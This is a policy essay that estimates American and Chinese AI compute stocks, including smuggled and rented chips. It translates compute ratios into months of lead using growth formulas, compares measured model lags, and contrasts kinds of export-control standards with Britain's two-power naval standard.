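Forecasts for 2026 have differed on whether Huawei's output would rise or fall. SemiAnalysis expected it to fall by more than half, to 62,000 B300-equivalents, IFP reports. Bloomberg's sources expected Huawei to make about 600,000 910Cs, roughly double the year before, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. SemiAnalysis had expected SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to have enough capacity to make the dies by the end of 2025, and did not blame a shortage of that capacity for the fall it forecast.

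Epoch AI's current estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, worth 880,000 H100-equivalents. It reached this by asking where the memory for each product would come from:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
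| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

IFP had calculated that China's own high-bandwidth memory would support only 275,000 910Cs in 2026, which is close to Epoch AI's figure for that source. IFP identified the bottleneck correctly, but its ceiling didn't include the 950PR, which gets around the bottleneck by using cheaper memory and accounts for half of Huawei's units.

Even so, Huawei's 2026 output comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's in H100-equivalents, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. McGuire aggressively assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips and also got 4%. Huawei's output is very uncertain relative to its size, but that uncertainty is small compared with Nvidia's output.

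Counting units overstates how much computing power other Chinese designers add. Alibaba's chip business, T-Head, has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but together they have only about as much computing power as 70,500 H100s.

#### Imported and smuggled chips

Zakaria is most confident about legal imports because the sellers are listed companies. Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million H20s before US restrictions stopped the sales in April 2025, and IFP's estimate is almost the same. Those H20s equal only 224,000 H100s in computing power. The 116,000 H800s that Nvidia sold to China before the ban of October 2023 provide about half as much, since an H800 has the arithmetic speed of an H100.

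His total doesn't include the H200s that the United States began to license in January 2026. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, write in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million of them by April. But in July the trade outlet Forkast reported that the licence conditions had made it commercially unviable for Nvidia to sell its most advanced hardware in China. It would be a mistake to count those orders as sales. If Nvidia did deliver 2 million H200s, the compute inside China would more than double.

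Estimates of smuggling start from court cases, press reports and trade records, then add an allowance for undetected smuggling. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from about 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, Zakaria used a simulation that drew each uncertain input at random 200,000 times, and got a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents. The median had been 240,000 before news broke of a plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, a single case that raised the estimate by 30%.

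Isabel Juniewicz's report of April 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, gives a higher estimate, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025 and a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. In the customs records she also examined, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with smuggling, though the records can't show which chips were in the servers.

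#### Rented chips and dead chips

Compute abroad is the largest item in Zakaria's table and the one he trusts least. His biggest entry is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. He scaled up his figure for the clusters he knew about to allow for ones he didn't. He asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say. The May 2026 post on cloud rental estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents are commercially available to rent worldwide, so supply does not tightly limit how much Chinese companies could rent.

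Zakaria doubts that Chinese developers can use this compute for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. But a developer can avoid them by putting the whole run in one foreign data centre, as ByteDance and Alibaba reportedly do. Rented chips therefore belong in an estimate of what Chinese developers can use, but not in an estimate of what Beijing could seize or keep running after a ban.

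Nobody has good figures for how many chips have stopped working. Smuggled chips may fail permanently sooner, since Nvidia would not service them. Subtracting failed chips would probably make little difference, though, while stocks are growing this fast. The oldest chips in Zakaria's count, the A100s and their Chinese variant the A800, make up about 3.5% of his total, so leaving them all out would barely change the result.

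### Why the published ratios differ

With the parts laid out, it is easier to see why experts who follow the same companies publish such different ratios.

CSIS arrived at roughly 3 to 1 by counting 14.3 million chips on the American side and 4.6 million on the Chinese side at the end of 2025. It acknowledged that the gap in computing power would be larger because American chips were better. About 1.9 million of the Chinese chips were H20s or a planned successor, and an H20 has only 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed. CSIS also projected 790,000 A800s and H800s, more than three times Zakaria's figure, but it left out smuggled chips and foreign clouds.

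AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1, and expected those shares to hold through 2027. So far they have not quite held. Juniewicz describes her figure of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents as roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. The American stock is 14.4 million, which gives the ratio of about 7 to 1 in Epoch AI's figures.

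In April 2026, Phillips-Robins and Tan put the ratio between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. They too compared stocks of chips, weighted by performance, but they don't show how they calculated the ratio. Given 14.4 million H100-equivalents on the American side, their range would mean that China had only 1.2 to 1.6 million. One could get a Chinese total that low by leaving out rented chips and using a low estimate for Huawei.

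Ratios above 20 to 1 compare flows:

| American lead | Source | What the ratio compares |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | CSIS | Number of chips, end of 2025 |
| 5 to 1 | AI Futures Project | Shares of advanced chips, 2024 |
| 7 to 1 | Epoch AI | Stocks in H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
| 9 to 1 up to 12 to 1 | Phillips-Robins and Tan | Stocks weighted by performance, early 2026 |
| About 25 to 1 | Epoch AI | Output of Nvidia and Huawei, 2026 |
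| 21 to 1 up to 49 to 1 | IFP | Compute produced in 2026, no exports or smuggling |

A stock ratio of 7 to 1 and the flow ratio of 31 to 1 that IFP calculated using TPP can both be correct. China's stock includes chips it bought legally or smuggled in earlier years, whereas IFP's flow counts only the chips each side makes and keeps. Over time, the stock ratio moves toward the flow ratio. Suppose the leader starts with 7 units and the rival with 1. If the leader's stock grows 2.5-fold in a year, it adds 10.5 units and ends with 17.5. If the rival adds one thirty-first as much, it ends with about 1.34, and the stock ratio rises from 7 to 1 to about 13 to 1.

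#### What exports do to the flow

IFP's calculation also shows how sensitive the flow ratio is to a few chips crossing the border. It assumes American output of 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, of which American buyers get 75%, or 5.17 million. China makes 167,000, so the ratio is 31. If smugglers took 4% of American output to China, or 276,000 B300-equivalents, and chipmakers couldn't make extra chips to replace them, American buyers would have 4.96 million, 4% fewer than before, and China would have 443,000. The ratio would fall by almost two-thirds, to 11.2.

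IFP ran the same calculation for exports of the B30A, a chip Nvidia proposed for China with half the B300's performance at about half the price. Some of the results depend on whether TSMC and its suppliers could increase production, or whether Chinese purchases would leave fewer chips for everyone else:

| Chips going to China in 2026 | Lead if production can expand | Lead if it can't |
|---|---|---|
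| None | 31 to 1 | 31 to 1 |
| 4% of American output, smuggled | 11.7 to 1 | 11.2 to 1 |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Large sales by all American firms | 1.6 to 1 | China ahead, 1.1 to 1 |

The 26% matches China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, so it is a plausible level of demand. The last row is a stress test, because companies such as Google and Amazon generally rent out their own chips rather than sell them.

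President Trump declined to allow the B30A and approved the H200 instead. In its Hopper report, IFP estimated that unlimited H200 exports would cut the American lead in 2026 production to somewhere between 6.7 to 1 and 1.2 to 1. For training with 8-bit numbers, the H200 gives 70% as much performance per dollar as the B300, and Chinese laboratories could match American clusters for about 50% more money. If developers learn to train with 4-bit numbers, the H200 gives only 20% as much performance per dollar.

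These forecasts cover one year's production and were made before Epoch AI raised its estimates for both Nvidia and Huawei, so their exact values are already out of date. The pattern should still hold, because China's own production is so low that every chip that reaches the country has a large effect on the ratio.

### How far one uncertain number moves the ratio

Zakaria's total of 1.25 million Ascends fits the higher estimate of Huawei's 2025 output, 800,000 chips, since SemiAnalysis put 2024 output at about 507,000. Using the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 instead, and leaving the rest of his count unchanged, removes 600,000 chips from China's stock. If those were all 910Cs, each worth about 0.77 of an H100, China's stock falls by about 460,000 H100-equivalents, while the American stock stays at 14.4 million.

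| Huawei's output in 2025 | Chips inside China | American lead | American lead counting chips available abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.36 million | 10.6 to 1 | 6.0 to 1 |
| 800,000 | 1.82 million | 7.9 to 1 | 5.1 to 1 |

The rows describe the same situation, but the lead over compute inside China's borders differs by about a third between them. One proposal in Congress would allow chip sales only when the ratio is above 10 to 1, so sales would be allowed using the first row's figure and forbidden using the second's. Including compute abroad makes the ratio less sensitive to Huawei, but only because it adds a million H100-equivalents, a figure that is itself very uncertain.

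The same disagreement causes more error in a flow ratio, the measure that gives the earliest warning that the rival is catching up. IFP converted five estimates of Huawei's 2025 output into B300-equivalents and got a range from 40,000 to 146,000. American firms made 3.67 million, so their output was between 25 and 92 times Huawei's.

Uncertainty about smuggling affects the ratio more than uncertainty about Huawei's chips. With Zakaria's figures for domestic chips and legal imports held fixed, varying smuggling across Epoch AI's range moves the lead over computing power inside China from 8.7 to 1 down to 4.9 to 1. Discounting the 910C to the 60% that DeepSeek measured moves it only from 7.9 to 1 up to 8.4 to 1. Better evidence on smuggling would therefore improve the ratio's accuracy more than better chip benchmarks would.

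Some estimates also share sources, so they don't independently confirm one another. Zakaria and IFP both use Epoch AI's data, and CSIS and IFP both rely on SemiAnalysis. If Epoch AI or SemiAnalysis has miscounted, several reports will share the error, even if the rival hides nothing.

Chips last for years, so an error in estimating one year's production carries over into later estimates of the total stock. If analysts count later years correctly, the error becomes a smaller share of the stock as the stock grows. An error of 460,000 H100-equivalents is about a quarter of 1.8 million but less than a tenth of 5 million. But an analyst who overlooked a source of memory or a smuggling route this year may well overlook it next year too. Phillips-Robins and Tan therefore think officials should decide in advance which mistake they would rather make. In their view, officials who most fear underestimating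 China should choose a conservative ratio, while those who most fear costing American firms sales for no security benefit should allow more exports.

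## How many months a compute ratio buys

Anyone who wants a compute lead in order to gain time has to convert a ratio into months. The conversion takes one line of arithmetic, but the result depends heavily on how fast the rival is growing and what it can copy. A tenfold lead may be worth 17 months or four.

### The formula

Suppose the leader's largest training run uses R times as much compute as the rival's, and the rival's largest run grows by a factor of g every year. After t years the rival's run is gᵗ times its present size. The rival reaches the leader's present level when gᵗ = R, and taking logarithms of both sides gives:

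time lead in years = ln R / ln g

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, still puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at fivefold a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, a twofold lead is worth about 5 months, a fivefold lead 12, a tenfold lead 17 and a twentyfold lead 22. Each doubling of the ratio adds the same 5 months but takes more compute than the last. If the rival has 10 units of compute, the leader needs 10 more units to go from parity to a twofold lead, and 100 more to go from tenfold to twentyfold.

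The calculation assumes that compute keeps growing at a constant rate and that both sides have the same algorithms, neither of which is quite true. Officials usually know the ratio of national compute stocks, not of training runs. To use that ratio for R, they must also assume that each side puts the same share of its stock into its largest run, which is not quite true either.

### Better algorithms shorten the lead

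Developers keep finding ways to get more out of each FLOP, so in a year the rival will be able to train a model as good as today's best with less compute than the leader used. Analysts account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year.

If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, effective compute grows by a factor of 30. When both sides have the same algorithms, the ratio between them doesn't change, but the rival covers the distance much faster:

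| Compute ratio | Months until the rival matches today's largest run (g = 5) | Months until it matches today's best model (g = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 12 | 6 |
| 10 | 17 | 8 |
| 20 | 22 | 11 |
| 30 | 25 | 12 |

The middle column is useful for estimating when the rival could carry out a run of a certain size. For someone planning to delay a model for safety tests, the last column is more useful because what matters then is how soon the rival has an equally good model.

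A lead of t years requires a compute ratio of gᵗ. At g = 30, Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months requires a ratio between 30 and 900 (30 × 30). A ratio of 30 is within the range of published estimates for annual production, but no published ratio is close to 900. A 24-month lead would need something besides chips, such as algorithms that the rival can't copy.

### How sure the growth rates are

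The fivefold figure for compute is fairly solid. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. If algorithms don't improve, a tenfold lead is worth 20 months at the low end of that interval and 15 months at the high end.

The sixfold figure for algorithms is a working assumption and much less certain. The dashboard lists software efficiency as a driver of AI progress but gives no annual rate. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allow a rough check. By Epoch AI's estimates, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used almost the same training compute, about 4×10²⁴ FLOP, for its R1 model of May 2025 and its V3.2 model of December 2025. The ECI score rose from 142.2 to 146.5, or about 8 points a year. The best models overall have gained 14 points a year from bigger training runs and better algorithms combined. If compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve sixfold, algorithms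 should supply a little over half of that gain (ln 6 / ln 30 = 53%), or about 7 points a year.

That is close to what DeepSeek managed. But it is one pair of models, each score could be off by several points, and DeepSeek may have gained some of its points by copying other developers' models. A threefold or a tenfold improvement would fit almost as well. The value of a tenfold lead, in months, then comes out as follows:

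| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Compute grows 4x | Compute grows 5x | Compute grows 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 17 | 15 |
| 3x | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| 6x | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 10x | 7 | 7 | 7 |

In the last three rows, the answer stays between 7 and 11 months. Whether the rival gets the better algorithms at all matters more than the differences between those rows.

Growth in compute may also slow. Developers have been lengthening their training runs by about 1.4x a year, but Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and it expects frontier models to reach that limit around 2027. If runs stop getting longer and nothing makes up for it, growth falls from 5x to about 3.6x a year. The same ratio buys a leader more time when everyone slows down, so a tenfold lead would then be worth 22 months instead of 17, or 9 instead of 8 with algorithmic progress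 included. Developers could make up for the shortfall by adding chips faster or spreading a run over several clusters.

### From a national stock to a single run

Take the leader with 100 units of compute and the rival with 10 again. If the leader puts 10% of its stock into its largest run and the rival puts in 30%, the runs are 10 units and 3 units, and a tenfold advantage in chips has become a 3.3-fold advantage in training. In general:

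ratio of largest runs = ratio of stocks × leader's share / rival's share

A ratio of 3.3 is worth 9 months at g = 5 and only 4 at g = 30.

The shares differ a great deal in practice. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute for all purposes at the end of 2025, and that the top American developers together probably used less than half. The developer with the most chips doesn't necessarily do the largest run, either. xAI had the smallest fleet of the five leading American developers at that date, with about 615,000 H100-equivalents to OpenAI's 1.7 million on Epoch AI's figures, yet it did the largest known run, Grok 4.

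A rival could also have the smaller share. If China's chips are scattered among many companies and the largest run gets only 5% of them, the leader's tenfold advantage in stock becomes twentyfold in training, worth 11 months at g = 30. If the rival's share is 30%, the leader can regain its tenfold advantage by raising its own share to 30%, though this would take chips away from experiments and paying customers.

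### A rival that grows more slowly

The g in the formula is the rival's growth, because the rival has to catch up. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and the rival's grows threefold, a tenfold lead is worth 25 months, instead of the 17 given by the leader's growth rate. If both sides also make sixfold algorithmic progress a year, the difference is smaller, with the lead worth between nine and ten months instead of eight.

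The larger effect comes later, as the ratio widens. The tenfold lead grows to nearly 17-fold after one year and 28-fold after two, when it amounts to a lead of about 14 months, even counting better algorithms. A widening ratio is the most plausible way for a short lead to become a long one, and there are signs that this has begun. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho thinks it unlikely that the gap between the two countries will narrow much in the next two or three years, and sees reasons for it to grow, such as the huge American data centres under construction. He quotes Tang Jie, the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), who said that the gap may be "actually widening".

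When growth slows, a measured lag can also understate how long a rival will take to reach the leader's present level. Analysts measure the lag by finding when the leader first had a model as good as the rival's best today, so it reflects how fast the leader grew in the past. If the rival is now growing more slowly than that, a measured lag of eight months may mean a wait of ten.

### Algorithms that spread late, or not at all

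If the rival's algorithms never improve, it has to catch up through compute alone, and a tenfold lead again amounts to 17 months. Most of the difference between a comfortable lead and a short one therefore depends on how quickly algorithmic ideas reach the rival.

Suppose ideas reach the rival six months late. If progress is sixfold a year, six months of it is worth a factor of about 2.4 (the square root of 6), so the effective ratio is 24 instead of 10, and the lead grows from 8 months to 11. Six months is a reasonable guess for a difficult idea. According to Ho, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, and several other developers had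 their own within months of its release. A developer that has understood an idea still needs to train a new model with it, which Ho supposes might take three months.

Ideas also travel in both directions. American developers read the methods that DeepSeek publishes. Copying therefore changes the ratio of effective compute only if the rival gains more from it than the leader does. Ho doubts that this effect is nearly large enough to make up for having a tenth of the compute. MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers that are supposed to benefit from copying, still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could take the results from others.

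Ho gives some reasons to think that a rival short of chips could find better algorithms on its own. Scarcity pushes a developer towards efficiency, and a failed gamble wastes less when the training run is small. But it takes compute to test ideas and to find out whether they still work at a larger scale. Some of the best ideas, including the Transformer, also save proportionally more compute in larger runs. Anthropic puts the case more strongly, calling algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute". If that is right, the leader's algorithms improve faster than the rival's, and the formula understates the lead. Ho comes to much the same conclusion and points out that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed modern language models and the first reasoning models.

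### Distillation

Distillation lets the rival train on the answers of the leader's model, so the rival benefits from a training run that the leader paid for. Distillation doesn't help the leader much, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from.

How much compute this saves depends on what one wants the copy to do. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and published their scores. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, and R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time.)

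| Model | Active parameters | MATH (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest copy is still good at mathematics but scores less than half as high as its teacher on science. Distillation can cut the compute a developer needs for mathematics alone by a factor of a hundred or more. For a model that is good at most things, Ho guesses that the saving is several-fold but less than tenfold. His evidence includes Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much data, partly thanks to distillation. He admits that the evidence is patchy and that some of it measures data while some measures parameters.

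In the formula, a threefold saving in compute reduces a tenfold ratio to 3.3 and cuts the lead from 8 months to 4. A sixfold saving cuts the lead to under 2 months, which is probably too short to be realistic, because a developer can't start distilling a model until it can use that model, and then has to collect the answers and train on them.

For the same reason, distillation can bring a rival close to the leader but not past it. A leader can also withhold its strongest model or offer it only to a few trusted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Reasoning models also learn partly by trial and error on practice problems, and a rival has to run that training on its own chips. Anthropic adds that distillation requires a minimum amount of compute, so chip controls limit it too.

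Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that it is uncertain whether existing American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibit distilling a competitor's model. Even a complete ban might do less than its supporters hope. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Brookings argued that the model was too close to the best American ones for distillation alone to explain the small gap.

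### Measured lags

Several organisations have measured how far behind the rival's models are. Some compare Chinese models with American ones. Others compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer.

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Chinese and American models, overall | 7 |
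| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open and closed models, overall | 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, overall | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, cyber tasks | 4 |

The average is seven months, but Epoch AI found a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Nearly all the recent figures, however, are between four and eight months, and Lohn's estimate of six months is in the middle of that range.

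These lags fit g = 30 much better than g = 5. A stock ratio of seven to one is worth 7 months at g = 30 and over 14 at g = 5. The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chinese developers may well be distilling, which would shorten the lag, and getting algorithms late, which would lengthen it, and the two effects could cancel out. It is still fair to conclude that the rival benefits from better algorithms as well as more chips. Ho also thinks, tentatively, that the gap in capability has stayed about the same for some years because the gap in compute has, which is what the formula predicts.

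#### Why the measurements differ

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI, rated DeepSeek V4 Pro using a method from school examinations (CAISI, 2026). It treated each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimated all the models' abilities and all the tasks' difficulties together. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. V4 Pro came out level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

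On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that no developer had seen. On one of these, which involves rewriting software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On GPQA, which is public, they scored 90% and 96%. A developer can tune a model to public tests, and a distilled model may be especially prone to this, so lags based on public tests are probably too short.

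A lead of eight months can be a large one. By CAISI's estimates, GPT-5.5 had more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. Gaps in points and gaps in months also don't always agree. Epoch AI measured a gap of four months between open and closed models and an average gap of 8 ECI points, but at 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress. One likely reason for the mismatch is that progress comes in jumps. If open models are level with closed ones until a new closed model jumps ahead, the next day they are many points behind but only a day behind in time.

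The size of the lead also depends on the task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model six months behind overall but only four months behind on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting its findings, instead shows open models further behind on cyber tasks than they are overall. The results for Kimi K3 were the most confusing. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing web pages, in tests where people compare the results, and cast doubt on the belief that China was six to twelve months behind. But when UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British and American government testers, tried it on cyber tasks, it performed significantly below the newest frontier models. For an official who wants the lead for cyber defence, the cyber result is more relevant.

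#### Open is not the same as Chinese

People often quote the lag of open models as if it were China's. The two lags are currently close because Chinese companies make most of the best open models. In April 2026, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI, and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, released the same day, scored 150.2.

But there are American open models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, and Meta used to publish its best ones. A strong American open model shortens the lag of open models but not that of Chinese models. Ho sees signs that Alibaba is moving towards closed releases. If other Chinese companies followed, open models might fall behind while Chinese models kept pace. Companies change their minds about publishing quite often. Baidu was committed to closed models until DeepSeek's success with R1, and Meta has moved away from open ones.

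Neither comparison covers models that developers have trained but not released. If American companies hold back their strongest models for longer than Chinese companies do, the real lead is larger than the measured one.

### Whether compute predicts capability

All of this assumes that more compute gives a better model, and some critics don't accept that. Epoch AI's own data supply them with good material:

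| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0×10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6×10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8×10²⁴ | 148 |

xAI used 86 times as much compute for Grok 4 as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.5. At g = 30 that should have bought a lead of nearly 16 months. Moonshot caught up in less than seven.

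Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, concludes that the link between large training runs and capability has broken. His main example is GPT-5. OpenAI used less compute for its pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, than for GPT-4.5's, but got a better model by putting more work into the later stages. Grogan also emphasizes that DeepSeek-R1 reportedly cost under $6 million, compared with forecasts of $5–10 billion for a frontier model.

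The price comparison is weak because it sets one developer's reported cost against another's forecast. Epoch AI's estimates, which are partly guesswork, suggest that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much compute for R1 as OpenAI did for o1, an impressive saving but far less than a thousandfold.

GPT-5 is a better example, but it shows that algorithms improve, which the formula already allows for. OpenAI had one of the largest chip fleets in the world, so GPT-5 doesn't show that a developer with few chips could have made it. Counting only the FLOP in the final training run leaves out the experiments that taught the developer how to do it. It also leaves out another developer's compute when a model is partly distilled from that developer's model, as Anthropic has accused Moonshot of doing with Claude.

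Ho thinks xAI probably used its compute inefficiently for Grok 4, and the estimate of how much it used is speculative. Single models are a poor guide to the link between compute and capability. The link looks much stronger across countries, since every model at the top of the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States, where most of the chips are. The formula is better suited to comparing two countries over several years than to predicting when one company will match another's model.

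Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, raise a different objection that these replies don't answer. They accept that compute limits who can do frontier research, but deny that it determines how dangerous an AI system is. The Ukrainian army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on Nvidia modules with about a fourteenth of the power of an H200. Someone in China has compiled a set of images for training a model to identify the radars and missile launchers on American destroyers. Neither use requires anything close to a frontier training run, so a lead of 8 or even 24 months would do nothing to prevent either.

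## Fixed margin, ratio, time lead or pegged threshold

Two standards that require the same lead today can require very different leads once the rival grows. In the earlier toy example, the leader has 100 units of compute and the rival has 10. Suppose the rival grows tenfold, to 100 units.

### What each form costs

Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and its rival has 10, and the rival then grows to 100. A leader that promised to keep a fixed margin of 90 units now needs 190, and its compute ratio has fallen from 10 to 1.9. If the rival's compute grows fivefold a year, the time lead has fallen from 17 months to under 5, counting compute alone. A leader that promised to keep a 10-to-1 ratio needs 1,000 units, so it has to add 900 while the rival adds 90.

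A time lead is in effect a ratio that changes with the rival's growth rate. To stay 17 months ahead, the leader needs to have today what the rival will have in 17 months. If the rival is still growing fivefold a year, the leader needs 1,000 units, the same as under a fixed ratio. If the rival's growth has slowed to a doubling each year, the leader needs 270 units, and if it has sped up to tenfold, about 2,700.

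A pegged threshold doesn't set how much compute the leader should have. Suppose officials let the rival buy as many units as it makes. It might make 5 and buy 5 at first, then make 50 and buy 50 later. Officials would have followed the rule whether the leader had 1,000 units by then or only 100. The rule limits only the share of the rival's stock that comes from the leader, in this case to half. If officials peg chip quality instead of quantity, even that limit disappears, because the rival can buy any number of chips as good as its own.

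Another standard is an absolute floor, the amount of compute that is enough for a stated task regardless of how much the rival has. If the leader needs 60 units to find the flaws in its essential software, it needs 60 at both dates.

| Standard | Units needed when the rival has 10 | Units needed when the rival has 100 | Extra units needed if the rival really has 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin of 90 | 100 | 190 | 20 |
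| Ratio of 10 to 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Time lead of 17 months, rival still growing fivefold a year | 100 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Time lead of 17 months, rival slowing to a doubling a year | 100 | 270 | 54 |
| Absolute floor of 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Pegged threshold | No requirement | No requirement | 0 |

The leader might have built much of this anyway. The world's AI computing capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year, or tenfold in two and a half years. If both sides grow at that rate, the leader reaches 1,000 units without extra effort. If the rival instead grows tenfold in 17 months, the leader has only about 370 units by then, 630 short of its ratio. Keeping a ratio requires a lot of extra building when the rival is growing faster, which is also when the leader is most worried.

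The rival can infer different things from each form. Under a 10-to-1 ratio, it should expect to have a tenth of the leader's compute for as long as the leader can maintain the ratio. Under a fixed margin, it can expect to get close to parity in relative terms. A time lead lets it have everything the leader has, but later. Under a pegged threshold, its own progress in making chips entitles it to buy more of them. An absolute floor implies that the leader won't respond to the rival's growth.

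### When the count is wrong

Suppose officials count 100 units and the rival really has 120. A leader that built 190 units to keep a fixed margin of 90 is only 70 ahead, and needs 20 more units to restore the margin. A leader that built 1,000 to keep a ratio of 10 to 1 has a ratio of only 8.3 to 1, and needs 200 more. Restoring the ratio takes more units, but the error does less harm in the meantime because the leader is still 880 units ahead.

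A fixed margin gets riskier as the totals grow. If the leader has 1,000 units and officials count 910 for the rival, but the rival really has 20% more than that, it has 1,092 and is already ahead. If computing power grows fivefold a year, the same error takes 1.4 months off a time lead, whether the lead was estimated at 5 months or 17. An error in the rival's estimated growth rate also changes the time lead.

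If a leader aims for a fixed margin or ratio, overestimating its rival makes it build more than it needs. Under a pegged threshold, the same mistake makes it sell more chips than it meant to. A cautious official would therefore use a high estimate of the rival's compute when setting a ratio and a low estimate of its production when setting a peg. An absolute floor avoids this problem, which is an advantage when uncertainty about smuggling alone can nearly halve the estimated American lead.

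The United States and China may not agree on who is ahead. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites a white paper from a Chinese government research academy that gives China about 39% of the world's "intelligent computing" capacity and the United States 31%. Epoch AI puts China's share at about 10% and the American share at about 72%. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a strategy of maintaining an American advantage requires an accurate measure of that advantage.

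### Britain's naval standards, 1889 to 1914

Governments have used such standards before. In 1889 the British government began a large shipbuilding programme to meet what became known as the two-power standard, a one-to-one ratio between its navy and two rival navies combined. Lord George Hamilton, the minister responsible for the navy, said that by 1894 the fleet would equal the combined fighting power of any two foreign navies, according to *British and Foreign Navies* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

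The number came from diplomacy, since France and Russia had the next strongest navies and were the pair most likely to join forces against Britain. Some members of Parliament wanted a better explanation, and one complained in Hansard's *Naval Defence Bill (No. 186)* of an "entire absence of argument or reasoning". Another critic calculated, in the 1889 debate that Hansard records, that existing spending would make the fleet worth £39.5 million by 1895 and that the programme would raise this to £49.5 million. Since a larger fleet loses more value each year, Britain would have to spend much more annually to maintain the new standard.

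The government put the programme into law so that later ministers could not change it without a new Act, as a speaker explained in Hansard's *Naval Defence Bill (No. 80)*. If this was meant to discourage other countries from competing, it doesn't seem to have worked, since Haas and Witkoski (2023) write that France and Russia increased their naval spending too.

People also disagreed about what the standard meant. In 1908 the Navy League, a British pressure group, defined it as a lead of at least 10% in large armoured ships, according to Papers Past's *The British Navy*, a newspaper report of the time. By then older ships were worth less, because in 1906 Britain had launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made all earlier designs obsolete. Sandhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, writes that this erased Britain's existing advantage and gave Germany a chance to compete.

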